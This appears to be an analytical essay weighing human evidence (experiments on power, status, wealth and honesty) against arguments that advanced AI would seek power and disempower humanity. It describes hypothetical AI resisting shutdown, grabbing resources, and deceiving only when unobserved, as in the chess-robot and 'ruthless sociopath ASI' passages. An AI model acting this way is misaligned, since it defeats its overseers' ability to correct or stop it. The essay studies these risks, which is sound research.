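In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro expects any sufficiently advanced AI to have certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that only wants to play chess. Even if it doesn't fear death or enjoy wealth, it has a reason to resist being switched off, because it couldn't play chess anymore, and a reason to break into other people's computers, because more computers would help it play.

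Omohundro's argument relies on the ideal maximizer, because he expects that a machine able to rewrite its own software will remove its irrationalities, including those that no competitor has yet exploited.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a version of the instrumental convergence thesis that doesn't need this step. He argued that some means make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The agent needs a goal about the future and enough understanding to see what would help achieve it. Bostrom denies that agents have a strong general reason to make all their beliefs consistent, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker has little to lose from inconsistency. Marta, whose preferences among the three railings are circular, can still see that a bridge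 needs steel and that steel costs money.

Bostrom discusses five of these means and comments on how people compare.

| Means | Why it helps with most goals | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working on its goal | They usually value survival for its own sake as well |
| Keeping the same final goals | A future self with other goals won't pursue the present ones | They often let their values drift, and sometimes change them knowingly, as when they decide to have a child |
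| Better thinking and more knowledge | It leads to better decisions | They leave a lot unlearned, because learning takes effort and they can ask experts |
| Better technology | It gets more out of the same materials | They sometimes resist it with good reason, like the Luddite weavers whose skills the new looms made worthless |
| Resources | Physical projects use them up | They seek far more than they need to live on, often for social reasons |

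People fit the thesis only loosely. Some of the exceptions are consistent with it, since a means is worth pursuing only if it helps more than it hinders. The drift in people's values is harder to reconcile with the thesis. An ideal maximizer would usually protect its utility function, because a successor with different goals would stop serving the present ones, but people seem not to mind much when their values change.

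The thesis can also be true and predict very little. If a seat on the city's planning committee would help Marta with her bridge, she has some reason to want the seat, but it doesn't follow that she will run for it, let alone try to get rid of the other members. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI disempowering humanity depends on a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of the leading defences establishes a strong enough version. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), one of the fullest statements of that case, holds that agents much more intelligent than people would "plausibly" have incentives to seek power over humans if their objectives were bad. So it matters how much power people want and what they want it for, as well as whether they want it.

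### What people pay to stay in charge

In 1938 Bertrand Russell distinguished people who want power as a means from people who want it as an end. The first kind start with another goal and want power to achieve it, while the second kind choose whatever goal is most likely to bring them power. Suppose Marta wants to be chief engineer because the chief engineer chooses the steel. Her rival for the job wants to be in charge of something, and would be just as happy running a cement works. While both are applying, nobody can tell from their behavior which motive each has.

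Economists have tried to separate wanting power for its own sake from wanting it for what it brings, by giving people power that is of no use to them. In early work on delegation, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) found that people kept decisions to themselves even in games where handing them over would have earned both sides more money. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) showed that people put a positive value on the right to decide, beyond what it earned them. But as Bartling and his colleagues acknowledged, and Pikulina and Tergiman also point out in *Preferences for Power* (2017), the subjects may have valued this right either because they liked affecting somebody else's earnings or because they disliked having somebody else affect theirs.

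For example, a woman might want to chair her residents' association to decide what colour her neighbours paint their doors, or to stop others from deciding the colour of hers.

People generally seem to care more about controlling their own lives than about having power over others. In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel ran an experiment that separately measured the wish for freedom of choice, the wish for power over others and the dislike of interference. Dislike of interference best explained participants' behaviour. Social psychologists reached a similar view from nine studies in Europe, the United States and India. People who experienced power as freedom from others wanted more of it, but experiencing it as influence over others did not predict wanting more. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, also satisfied the desire for power.

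Wanting power over one's own affairs is closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom describe than wanting to dominate people would be. Other people can get in the way of whatever someone is trying to do, so being left alone is useful to almost everyone. The same wish could still be harmful in a machine. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off to prevent interference with its chess. But the subjects in these studies apparently stopped wanting power once they had enough to run their own affairs, whereas a strong version of instrumental convergence would predict that they keep wanting more.

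### Power that is good for nothing

Some people like having power over others for its own sake. Pikulina and Tergiman tested for this with a game in two parts. In one part, a player can either let herself and a partner have $12.30 each, or pay a small amount, such as 50 cents, to choose how much the partner gets, from nothing to $16.30. If she pays and gives the partner $15, she may have wanted the partner to have $15, or she may have wanted to be the one who decided.

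In the other part of the game, she chooses between two fixed outcomes: $12.30 each, or $11.80 for her and $15 for the partner. If she wanted the partner to get $15, she should still be willing to give up 50 cents for it. If she takes the equal split, she must have been paying to choose.

About 36 per cent of subjects valued power in this sense, and some of them also cared what the partner got. About 47 per cent behaved like the self-interested agents in economics textbooks. The 28 per cent who valued power but did not care what the partner got gave up more than a tenth of their possible earnings for it. The amounts they then handed out covered almost the whole range from nothing to the maximum.

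This taste is narrow. People paid to decide exactly what another person would get, but had much less interest in merely affecting the world. When Pikulina and Tergiman replaced the partner with a charity, hardly anyone paid just for the power to choose. The same was true when paying only caused a computer to pick the partner's earnings at random.

Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, studied the question more directly, with 1,800 people in the United States, Mexico, Britain, Germany, Poland and Portugal. Each participant first chose repeatedly between two ways of paying a pair of strangers. The first option gave each stranger 2,000 points. The second gave one stranger 3,000 and the other a smaller amount, which a computer adjusted each round until the participant had no preference. If that happened at 900, for example, the participant considered 2,000 points each just as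 good as 3,000 for one stranger and 900 for the other.

The participant then faced the same two options for a new pair of strangers. She could either pay to choose between them herself or let another participant choose. Her earnings didn't depend on which option was chosen, she had no preference between them, and nobody was watching, so the choice's only value to her was as an exercise of power.

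| What participants did | Share of the 1,514 with a measurable point of indifference | Average sum given up, as share of their budget |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to make the choice | 41.4% | 8.2% |
| Paid nothing either way | 39.8% | none |
| Paid to avoid the choice | 18.8% | 4.7% |

Some of these people were probably careless. But carelessness should make people look averse to power about as often as it makes them look fond of it, and more than twice as many paid to keep the choice as paid to give it up. People who were nearly, but not completely, indifferent also had a small, ordinary reason to choose for themselves. That could inflate the 41.4 per cent a little, though it can't explain why nearly a fifth of people paid to have somebody else decide.

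The people who paid most to choose also cared less about equality and thought better of authoritarian government, which suggests that the experiment measured a preference they also have outside it. But on average, participants valued useless power at only 2.5 per cent of the budget. Gomez-Martinez and Herz say they can't compare the strength of this preference with that of the desire for useful power.

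Most people will not pay for power over others once it has stopped being useful, and some will pay to be rid of it, but a large minority still want it. The experiments don't show why. That minority may have inherited the taste, or they may have come to like control for itself after years of finding it useful. The distinction matters for AI because a machine could acquire the taste the second way, without inheriting it.

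### Respect, and enough money

People can also get their way because others look up to them. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that a person receives from others. People have to defer to someone powerful because she can hire, fire and punish, but they choose to defer to someone of high status, usually in the hope of help or advice. For example, a supervisor who got his job from his uncle may have power but no status.

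Anderson and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that the desire for status is fundamental. People's happiness, self-esteem and health seem to depend on how much others respect them. They watch closely for changes in rank, prefer groups in which they stand higher, and react strongly when someone threatens their position. These patterns held across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities. Other psychologists disagree, and several well-known lists of basic human motives leave status out.

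Anderson and colleagues had two reasons to expect what they found. Higher status helped human ancestors survive and reproduce, as it does in many social species, so people may have evolved a desire for it. High status also brings influence and better access to scarce resources today, so people would have reason to seek it even without an evolved desire for it. The review's findings fit either explanation, which limits their value as evidence about agents that did not evolve.

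Money is different, because many people say they would eventually have enough. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would want in it. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, according to their article *Is modern economics built on a lie?* for CUSP, a research centre on sustainable prosperity. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in some countries most chose $1 million or less. Between 8 and 39 per cent of people, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. These people tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence.

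This is limited evidence, because ten million dollars is more than almost anybody has, and a person who would stop there may still spend her whole life trying to get richer. Economists also objected that new wants appear as soon as people satisfy the old ones, citing American survey data from 1975 to 1991. Bain and Bongiorno reply in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* that the earlier analyses used highly selective parts of those data. But no survey can establish that a person who imagines stopping at $10 million really would.

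If people do stop seeking more power and resources, the reason matters. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, which sounds like a modest goal. When it has made them, it might be 99.9 per cent sure that it has counted correctly. A recount would raise this to 99.99 per cent, so an ideal maximizer with nothing better to do would recount, then build better instruments and recount again, for as long as the probability each check added outweighed the resources it used. A retired dentist with $10 million could reason the same way, buying a second house in case the first one floods and hiring guards for both. Most people with her money would presumably rather spend their time on leisure.

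Her restraint is consistent with being a maximizer, since more money would take up time she values more. Bostrom himself says that an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources if it lacks the technology to acquire them easily or turn them into something useful. The survey doesn't show whether people stop for this kind of reason or because they don't push any aim to its limit. If they stop because gathering more isn't worth the effort, an agent that could do it easily might go much further than they do. If they stop because they don't push any aim to its limit, then a capable learner can have that trait, which is good news.

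The minority whose wants have no limit also has disproportionate influence. Pikulina and Tergiman note that people who value power are more likely to seek positions of authority and to get them. A government can therefore be much more ambitious than most of the people it governs.

### Humans and the other animals

Whatever individuals want, humans as a species have taken a large share of the planet's resources. They turned forests and grasslands into farms and hunted many large animals to extinction, and whether chimpanzees survive now depends mostly on what people decide. Humans did this despite making the Allais choices and paying too much for long shots.

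Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build on this record in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As *IABIED Book Review* summarizes the argument, humans show that general intelligence can transform the world, because they had more of it than other animals and used it to remake the world to suit themselves. The book predicts that a machine much more intelligent than people, with aims unlike theirs, would cause human extinction even if it didn't hate anybody. According to *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the book's website, the problem is indifference, since an AI could have any number of strange aims that "happy and alive and free" humans are not the best way to fulfil.

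Human history supports the part about indifference quite well. A farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat has nothing against the herons there, and he may never have wanted power over anything bigger than his farm. Yet enough such farmers can leave the herons with nowhere to live. So a species can displace others even if its members are inconsistent and mostly unambitious, and the third step of the argument from human ambition depends on exactly this. But because displacement doesn't require ambition, the fate of the herons is weak evidence that capable agents want power.

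Clever people are not especially powerful or dangerous, and some critics raise this as an objection to the argument. But differences in intelligence between people are very small compared with the gap between a person and a chimpanzee. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains. Charm or family money may well outweigh a small advantage in intelligence but would not outweigh a large one.

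A large advantage in intelligence doesn't always bring control either. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a short online essay, questions the analogy that compares AI and humans to humans and chimpanzees, though it calls the analogy "pretty compelling" at first sight. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than most of the animals around them. They eat some monkeys, but they have never been able to decide whether monkeys as a whole survive. So something happened with humans that did not happen with earlier increases in intelligence.

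In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that humans became dominant through cumulative culture, the practice of learning what earlier generations worked out and adding to it. Nobody invents a plough, a calendar and a system of irrigation in one lifetime. On this view, a single human mind without a society behind it would not have achieved much. Levy concludes that AIs that rely on processing power alone, without the support of culture, are unlikely to outcompete people.

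Levy seems to be right about humans. A castaway who had never learned anything from anyone would probably not survive the winter. But his conclusion about AI depends on the phrase "processing power alone", which doesn't describe language models. They begin by learning from an enormous quantity of human writing, so they start with much of the culture that Levy thinks is decisive. They might still lack the parts that people never write down, and they would need ways to pass on their own discoveries. But copies of a program can share what they learn more easily than people can, so culture could be one of AI's advantages.

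Humans are also only one case. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, and people cleared land wherever it did, so the clearing wasn't a local accident. But all the farmers belonged to one species and had inherited the same motives, so the separate origins of farming aren't independent tests of what capable agents do.

### What evolved ambition can prove

Suppose someone gives even odds to the claim that goals in general lead capable agents to seek power. If the claim is true, people would very probably seek power, with a likelihood of, say, 0.95. If it is false, they would still probably seek it, because evolution is likely to have given them a taste for rank, so she puts that likelihood at 0.8. After seeing that people do seek power, her probability for the claim should be

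(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.95 / 1.75 ≈ 0.54.

The evidence of power-seeking from all of human history has changed her estimate by only four percentage points. The numbers are illustrative, but more examples of people seeking power wouldn't help her decide between the two views, because she already expected such examples under both.

She would learn more from things that evolution could not have taught people to want. Patents and bank balances are too recent for natural selection to have produced a taste for them as such. If goals in general lead agents to pursue useful means, people should pursue patents and bank balances once they understand their uses. If not, people might still pursue them through some older motive, but this is much less certain. With likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.45, the same calculation gives 0.9 / 1.35, or about 0.67.

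The figure of 0.45 depends on how much of the wish for money is a wish for status. Bostrom thinks people accumulate much of their wealth to gain status, mates, friends and influence. A person with an inherited taste for rank would pursue anything her neighbours admired, including money. Someone who takes this seriously might raise the likelihood from 0.45 to 0.7.

| Observation | Likelihood if goals in general lead to it | Likelihood if they don't | Ratio | Probability, from even odds |
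|---|---|---|---|---|
| People seek power | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.54 |
| People seek means that evolution never met | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| The same, if they seek them mostly for status | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 0.56 |

Power and money shouldn't both be counted in full, because one inherited taste for rank could explain both, so the two observations aren't independent on each view. Multiplying 1.19 by 2.00 as if they were independent gives a ratio of about 2.4 and a probability of 0.70, which is too high.

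### Tax returns, monasteries and uranium

Most of the evidence about human ambition concerns motives that evolution had ample opportunity to shape. The subjects who paid to decide a stranger's earnings were in a situation much like the one their ancestors faced when someone divided a carcass. The desire for respect and the wish not to be controlled by others are just as old. People have also long wanted land and food, which make up much of what humans took from other species.

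Better evidence comes from duller behaviour. Bostrom's example is the tax return. People with every sort of final goal fill one in, because failing to do so leads to trouble that would get in the way of nearly anything else they want. Nobody has an inborn drive to file taxes, and few people do it to impress the neighbours. The same goes for a pension that nobody else knows about, or a patent that a firm takes out so that a competitor can't block its product. (An inventor who frames the patent and hangs it in the hall is back to seeking status.)

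Institutions with unusual goals can also accumulate resources. Medieval Cistercian monks gave up personal property, yet their order became one of the great landowners of Europe, because even monks devoted to prayer need food and shelter. Some abbots surely enjoyed their rank, but the order also gathered wealth to support its religious life.

Uranium may be the clearest case of people seeking a resource because it is useful. Until physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, hardly anyone wanted it except to colour glass and pottery. Within a few years, governments were competing to control the mines. No one had inherited a liking for uranium, and its usefulness for bombs and nuclear power explains almost all of the change. The example shows how quickly capable agents take up a new means once they understand it, but the ends it served may have been very old, since rivalry between groups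 certainly predates physics.

These are everyday and historical observations that nobody has carefully quantified, so the likelihood of 0.45 remains a guess. They support Bostrom's thesis as he stated it, because people keep recognizing and pursuing whatever helps with their aims, including things that no ancestor ever wanted. They give much less support to the strong version that Thorstad thinks the case for catastrophe requires. People don't usually try to seize the treasury, although controlling it would help with almost anything they might want to do. An attempt would almost certainly fail and lead to prison, so a maximizer in their position wouldn't try either. But many people would leave the money alone even if they were sure of getting away with taking it, and the usefulness of money can't explain that.

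## Why do most people not pursue their goals ruthlessly?

Suppose a city councillor is delaying the permit for Marta's bridge, and she finds out that he is having an affair. If she threatened to tell his wife, she might have the permit by Friday. Most people in her position wouldn't make the threat, and many would never think of it, even though it would help with something they had worked on for years.

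Several things could be holding her back. The councillor might go to the police or retaliate. She may not be calculating enough to see the opportunity. She wants other things besides the bridge, and a feud with the council could spoil them. Perhaps she couldn't bear to be a blackmailer.

These restraints would affect AI differently. Fear of retaliation wouldn't restrain a machine that was stronger than everyone else, and a very clever machine wouldn't overlook opportunities to gain by being ruthless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Steven Byrnes argues that evolution restrained people by giving them social instincts. An AI that chooses its actions by searching for whatever achieves its goal would lack these instincts by default. He expects such a system to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

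If Byrnes is right, human restraint shouldn't reassure us about a machine without those instincts, though it might have some other source of restraint. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives can be quite unlike ours, as long as they lead to safe behaviour whenever it has a chance to go rogue. But then human restraint isn't evidence that the AI will have those motives.

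### How approval reward works

Byrnes compares the brain to an AI system that learns by reinforcement, in which a reward signal strengthens whatever led to it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into a system that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired one that supplies the rewards, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry. Approval reward would be another of these built-in signals.

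In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes says the signal is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. If Zoe seems pleased while talking to Marta, Marta feels good, and if Zoe seems annoyed, Marta feels bad. So Marta comes to want Zoe to like her and what she is doing. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes adds that the approval of friends and idols matters most. Thirteen-year-olds, for example, copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

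The signal also fires, more weakly, when Marta only imagines what Zoe would think. Byrnes guesses that a typical person may turn to such thoughts 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing. When someone important to Byrnes compliments one of his essays, he feels an urge to reread it, he thinks because he enjoys imagining that person reading each paragraph. On his account, pride is this enjoyment of imagining another person's admiration.

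Approval reward can therefore respond to a person's thoughts as well as their actions, so a plan to cheat can feel unpleasant as soon as they consider it. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices it following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want its owner to see it following the rules, so it might still break them in private.

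Approval reward can also affect which desires people want to have. Wanting something mainly makes you more likely to get it, so an agent without approval reward should be glad to have whatever desires it has. But people often wish they wanted something else. Suppose a woman likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers and look down on readers, she will probably think of walking as what she really wants and of reading as a bad habit. If her friends were bookish, she would probably think the opposite. According to Byrnes, when she thinks of herself as someone who wants to read, she also thinks of how that person looks to others, which triggers approval reward or its opposite. So people tend to endorse the desires that would impress their friends and idols.

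This would also explain why it bothers people so little when their values change. Someone whose friends admire open-mindedness may be proud of having changed her mind.

### The 18-year-old who plans to become a doctor

Approval reward could also explain how people carry out long plans. In Byrnes's example, an 18-year-old plans to become a doctor in 15 years and takes a chemistry class. AI systems that learn by reinforcement usually give less weight to later rewards. If a reward lost 1 per cent of its value for each day of delay, then a reward 15 years (5,475 days) away would keep only

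0.99⁵⁴⁷⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁴

of its value, which wouldn't get anybody to a chemistry class. The daily loss would have to be about 0.013 per cent for half the value to survive. But Byrnes thinks the discount rate is beside the point, because the student has never been a doctor and can't have learned from that reward.

So something has to make the chemistry class attractive now, and Byrnes thinks it is almost always approval reward. The student tells her friends about the plan, or imagines telling them, and feels proud. Someone saving up for a car likewise enjoys being a person who saves. The student still needs consequentialist planning to work out that doctors have to know chemistry, but pride makes her act on it today.

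On this account, perseverance and restraint can have the same source. Bribing an examiner might also bring the student closer to being a doctor, but she couldn't be proud of it, so it lacks the immediate reward of the chemistry class. Byrnes thinks people are so used to this that they distrust anyone who follows a long plan without social approval. His example is "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate the money. Most people used to assume that anyone who said they were doing this really wanted the money and status. He thinks the practice has spread because a community now admires it.

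The approval-reward account risks explaining too much. If someone pays into a pension that nobody else knows about, a defender of the account can always say that the saver imagines somebody admiring her prudence. Shard theory, which traces behaviour to motives that depend on the situation, has the same problem. The approval-reward account is more informative if researchers can identify people who have little approval reward and see how they behave.

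### What is still hypothesis

Neuroscientists have not found the mechanism that Byrnes proposes. He thinks a small circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem produces approval reward, along with compassion and spite. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) presents this as a sketch. In the discussion under *Social drives 2*, he says that the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy are, as far as he knows, "not yet known to science".

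The claim that approval shapes behaviour doesn't depend on that circuit. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have spread norms since early in human history by acting as rewards and punishments. People disagree more about how much of this is innate. According to Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, many researchers think people have psychological mechanisms for learning norms, following them and punishing violators. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes that people inherit such specialized mechanisms genetically and argues that a cultural explanation fits the evidence better. An innate liking for approval would be much less specialized than innate mechanisms for norms, so Heyes could be right about those mechanisms without refuting Byrnes. But if culture alone can produce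 a liking for approval, a learner without human genes might acquire it too.

One of Byrnes's readers raised a different problem, which is that approval reward explains why Carol would be honest among people who admire honesty, but explains less clearly why she would punish a liar. Punishing him impresses people only if they already take punishment as a sign that someone values honesty. Byrnes replied that people first get angry at anyone who makes their own lives worse. Everyone then learns to read anger as a sign of what someone cares about, so Carol can show that she values honesty by getting angry at liars. He admits that he hasn't worked out the first step in detail.

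*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* suggests another source of restraint. People constantly simulate one another to get along, and they often feel good doing what they expect someone else to want, even a stranger. On this view, Marta might hold back because she can imagine how the threat would feel to the councillor, regardless of what anyone would think of her.

### Three rival explanations

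Byrnes calls the existing explanations of human restraint "wrong, handwavy, or otherwise unsatisfying", but he doesn't say much about why.

One rival explanation is that ruthlessness doesn't help people get what they want. People are fairly evenly matched, a few of them together can overpower almost anyone, and courts and employers punish those who cheat. Byrnes replies that institutions depend on trustworthy people. Someone who buys a burglar alarm has to trust the installer, and a country has to trust the people who count the votes and the soldiers who guard the weapons. If all of them were looking for a chance to betray everyone else, no set of rules would work. He also points out that a good constitution isn't enough to fix a corrupt country. He guesses that about 99 per cent of people take pride in following norms and punishing those who break them, which gives institutions a chance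 of restraining the rest.

That seems right, but it also shows the limits of Byrnes's account. People in corrupt countries presumably have the same innate rewards as the Swiss, so approval reward can't explain the difference. Approval reward makes people want to do what those around them admire, and Byrnes accepts that this can include being ruthless.

Another possibility is that people aren't able or reflective enough to be ruthless. They follow habits, miss opportunities and rarely ask what would best serve their goals. If that is the reason, greater intelligence would remove the restraint.

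People's many motives might also keep each other in check. But having several aims doesn't by itself make an agent considerate. Byrnes describes an agent with two aims and diminishing returns to each, as with the utility function

U = log X + log Y,

where X and Y are the resources it devotes to the two aims. With 10 units, it spends 5 on each, and neither aim ever takes over. If it can steal another 10 units at no risk, it takes them and spends 10 on each. Its aims limit each other, but they don't protect the person it steals from. For that, at least one motive has to concern other people or the agent's own conduct, as sympathy and pride do.

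| Explanation | Psychopaths | Conduct nobody sees | Rulers without checks | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval reward | More ruthless than others with the same ability and power | Mostly follows norms, out of pride | Get worse if surrounded by flatterers | Fare badly unless admired people object |
| Even match and punishment | As restrained as anyone facing the same penalties | Much worse than public conduct | Usually ruthless | Fare badly if they are weak |
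| Limited ability or reflection | Ruthless only if they are abler | People take obvious gains and miss subtle ones | Ruthless if clever or well advised | Fare no worse than anyone else |
| Many motives | Ruthless if they lack certain motives | Depends on which motives are active | Restrained unless power weakens some motives | Depends on which motives are active |

The explanation from many motives makes the vaguest predictions, because it doesn't specify which motives matter.

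### Lost wallets and anonymous gifts

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested honesty with 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. A research assistant told an employee at the counter of a bank, hotel, museum, post office or public office that he had found a wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The wallet was a transparent card case holding a key, a grocery list and business cards with the owner's email address. Some wallets also held $13.45 in local money, adjusted for purchasing power, and in three countries some held $94.15. The researchers counted how many employees wrote to the owner within 100 days. They also asked 299 members of the public and 279 leading academic economists to predict the results for the United States.

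| Money in the wallet | Reported, 40 countries | Reported, US, UK and Poland | Public's forecast for the US | Economists' forecast for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 51% | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | not tested | 72% | 55% | 66% |

People were more honest when they had more to gain by keeping the wallet. Limited ability doesn't easily explain this, since keeping $94 takes no cunning. Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain it either, since the effect of adding money didn't depend much on security cameras, witnesses, or the strictness of lost-property laws in different American states. The wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98 per cent of the money, so employees weren't taking the cash before returning them.

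Some of the honesty came from concern for the owner. People were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with a key, which was useful only to the owner, than a wallet with the same money and no key. In surveys, people said that failing to return a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money. Cohn and colleagues conclude that people don't want to see themselves as thieves. This fits Byrnes's account of pride, though it would also fit a cultural account like Heyes's.

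The setting probably encouraged honesty. The employees were at work, and a stranger knew they had the wallet. Scientific American notes that the study doesn't show what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street. Ethics Unwrapped adds that the person handing in the wallet appeared to be acting honestly, which may have prompted the employee to do the same. Return rates also ranged from 14 to 76 per cent between countries, so honesty depends heavily on where people live.

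People look more selfish in anonymous dictator games. One player gets some money, such as $10, and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. In 2011 the economist Christoph Engel pooled more than a hundred such studies and found that people gave away 28 per cent of the money on average, while 36 per cent of people gave nothing. In most of these experiments, the researchers could see what each person gave. When Elizabeth Hoffman and her colleagues ran a version in 1994 in which even the researchers couldn't see this, about two thirds of people kept everything.

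Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes later added an option to leave the game. After deciding how to split $10 with a stranger, people could instead take $9 and leave, and the stranger would never learn there had been a game. About a third of them took the $9. A selfish person would do better to keep the $10, and a generous one could keep $9 and give the stranger a dollar. Those who left seem to have paid a dollar to avoid disappointing someone they would never meet. Hardly anyone paid to leave when the stranger wasn't going to learn where any money had come from.

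Together, these studies suggest that what other people think makes a large difference, but that some restraint remains when nobody can find out. Approval reward predicts both, since an imagined audience should have a weaker effect than a real one. The higher honesty in the wallet study makes sense if keeping a stranger's wallet is theft and keeping an experimenter's gift isn't. But we can't use approval reward to predict how strong the imagined audience's effect will be, and a theory that allowed any strength would fit almost any result.

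### Psychopaths

Psychopaths feel little empathy or guilt and readily use others. Byrnes, who calls them sociopaths, thinks that most of them feel very little approval reward. In *Social drives 2* he suggests that their physiological arousal is unusually low, which weakens their social rewards but leaves drives such as hunger at normal strength. He also thinks this explains why they so readily appeal for pity, a tactic that has no downside for them if they don't mind what others think.

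By common estimates, psychopaths make up about 1 per cent of adults but a much larger share of prisoners. They live under the same laws as everyone else and are not, on average, noticeably more intelligent. So neither fear of punishment nor a lack of ability explains why other people are more restrained than psychopaths. This evidence is partly circular, because psychologists use callous behaviour to identify psychopaths. But it does show that a person can have ordinary intelligence and many motives without the usual restraint.

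Psychopaths are not ideal maximizers either. Koenigs, Kruepke and Newman (2010) had prisoners play two games for money. In the dictator game, psychopaths with low anxiety gave away less than other prisoners. In the second game, a player could accept an offered share of some money or reject it and leave both players with nothing. The same psychopaths were more likely to reject low offers, and so ended up with less money. A common checklist for diagnosing psychopathy also includes a lack of realistic long-term goals. Byrnes's doctor example would lead us to expect this of people who take little pride in a plan, though someone who is easily bored would also struggle with long plans.

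People can also want approval while feeling little sympathy. One of Byrnes's readers reported feeling almost no guilt or concern for others, yet being extremely sensitive to their opinions. Byrnes could only speculate about the causes, but if the description is accurate, caring about approval isn't enough to make someone considerate.

### Power without checks

In Belgium, Leopold II was a constitutional king who had to work with a parliament. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession, with no parliament there to stop him. His agents took hostages, mutilated people and killed them to make villages deliver rubber, and the population probably fell by millions. Leopold had the same innate motives and intelligence in both countries, so the contrast supports the view that much of people's restraint comes from checks on their power.

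Leopold's case doesn't refute the other explanations. He worked hard to look like a philanthropist, and he gave up the Congo after missionaries and journalists exposed what was happening there. So he cared about his reputation among Europeans but not among the Congolese.

Historical cases also make power look more corrupting than it is, because people often have to be ruthless to gain absolute power. An experiment can avoid this problem by giving power to people who didn't seek it. Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let leaders decide how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could increase their own pay by choosing options that reduced the group's total, and those with more followers or more freedom of choice did so more often. Leaders who were more honest behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effects of power.

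Approval reward could make the problem worse. Byrnes notes that powerful people can choose their company, and flatterers are pleasant to be around. Subordinates also want a powerful person's approval, so even frank people may become flatterers. A ruler can then behave terribly and be met only with admiration. The imagined audience can also change. Another of Byrnes's readers reported deliberately replacing it with a fictional character and then feeling proud of selfish acts for the first time.

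Byrnes has gone back and forth on whether pride can survive a great imbalance of power. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he presents the argument as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people are honest because they can always imagine being caught, and that a sufficiently powerful agent could make plans in which being caught was inconceivable. The optimist replies that Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public, which suggests that he cares more about being honest and correct than about being liked. The optimist also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who had great though not absolute power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's view, stayed "pretty sane and humble". Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive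 extreme differences in power, but only under certain conditions. The historical record suggests that those conditions are uncommon.

### People who don't count

If approval reward restrains people, it should restrain them least in how they treat those whose opinions they ignore. Byrnes expects the displeasure of enemies and people who seem unimportant to have little effect, and thinks an enemy's anger can even be enjoyable. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he discusses dehumanization in connection with a related signal, sympathy reward, which makes people feel good when their friends are happy and bad when their friends suffer.

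The explanation from power also predicts that outsiders will suffer, since the victims of conquest and slavery have usually been weaker than those who mistreated them. But it doesn't easily explain why others treat some weak people well. Most families look after a frail grandmother even though she can't retaliate against them. Sympathy and love explain this better than fear does, and the approval of neighbours probably helps.

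The Quakers of Pennsylvania provide a better test, because their treatment of outsiders changed while the balance of power stayed much the same. In the early eighteenth century, many respected Quakers owned slaves. Campaigners such as John Woolman spent decades persuading them that this was shameful, and in 1776 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting told its members to free their slaves or face expulsion. Because the rule threatened punishment, pride can't explain the whole change. But the people the Quakers enslaved were no more able to retaliate than before, and the members who voted for the rule were giving up a profitable practice that the law still allowed.

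## Where is training an AI like human learning, and where does the comparison fail?

The Quakers who gave up slavery had inherited some of their motives, learned others while growing up, and changed under the influence of people they admired. An AI system gets its motives, if it has any, from training. To apply a lesson from people to AI, one has to decide which source of human motives resembles that training. Researchers have given two answers, which lead to different lessons.

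### Evolution or a lifetime

Some researchers compare training to evolution and the trained AI to a person. People's evolved motives don't aim at reproduction, and Byrnes thinks this illustrates that a system won't necessarily want what its training rewarded, even if it fully understands what that was. People are the only creatures known to understand what evolution selected them for, and a biologist who understands genetic fitness may still use contraception.

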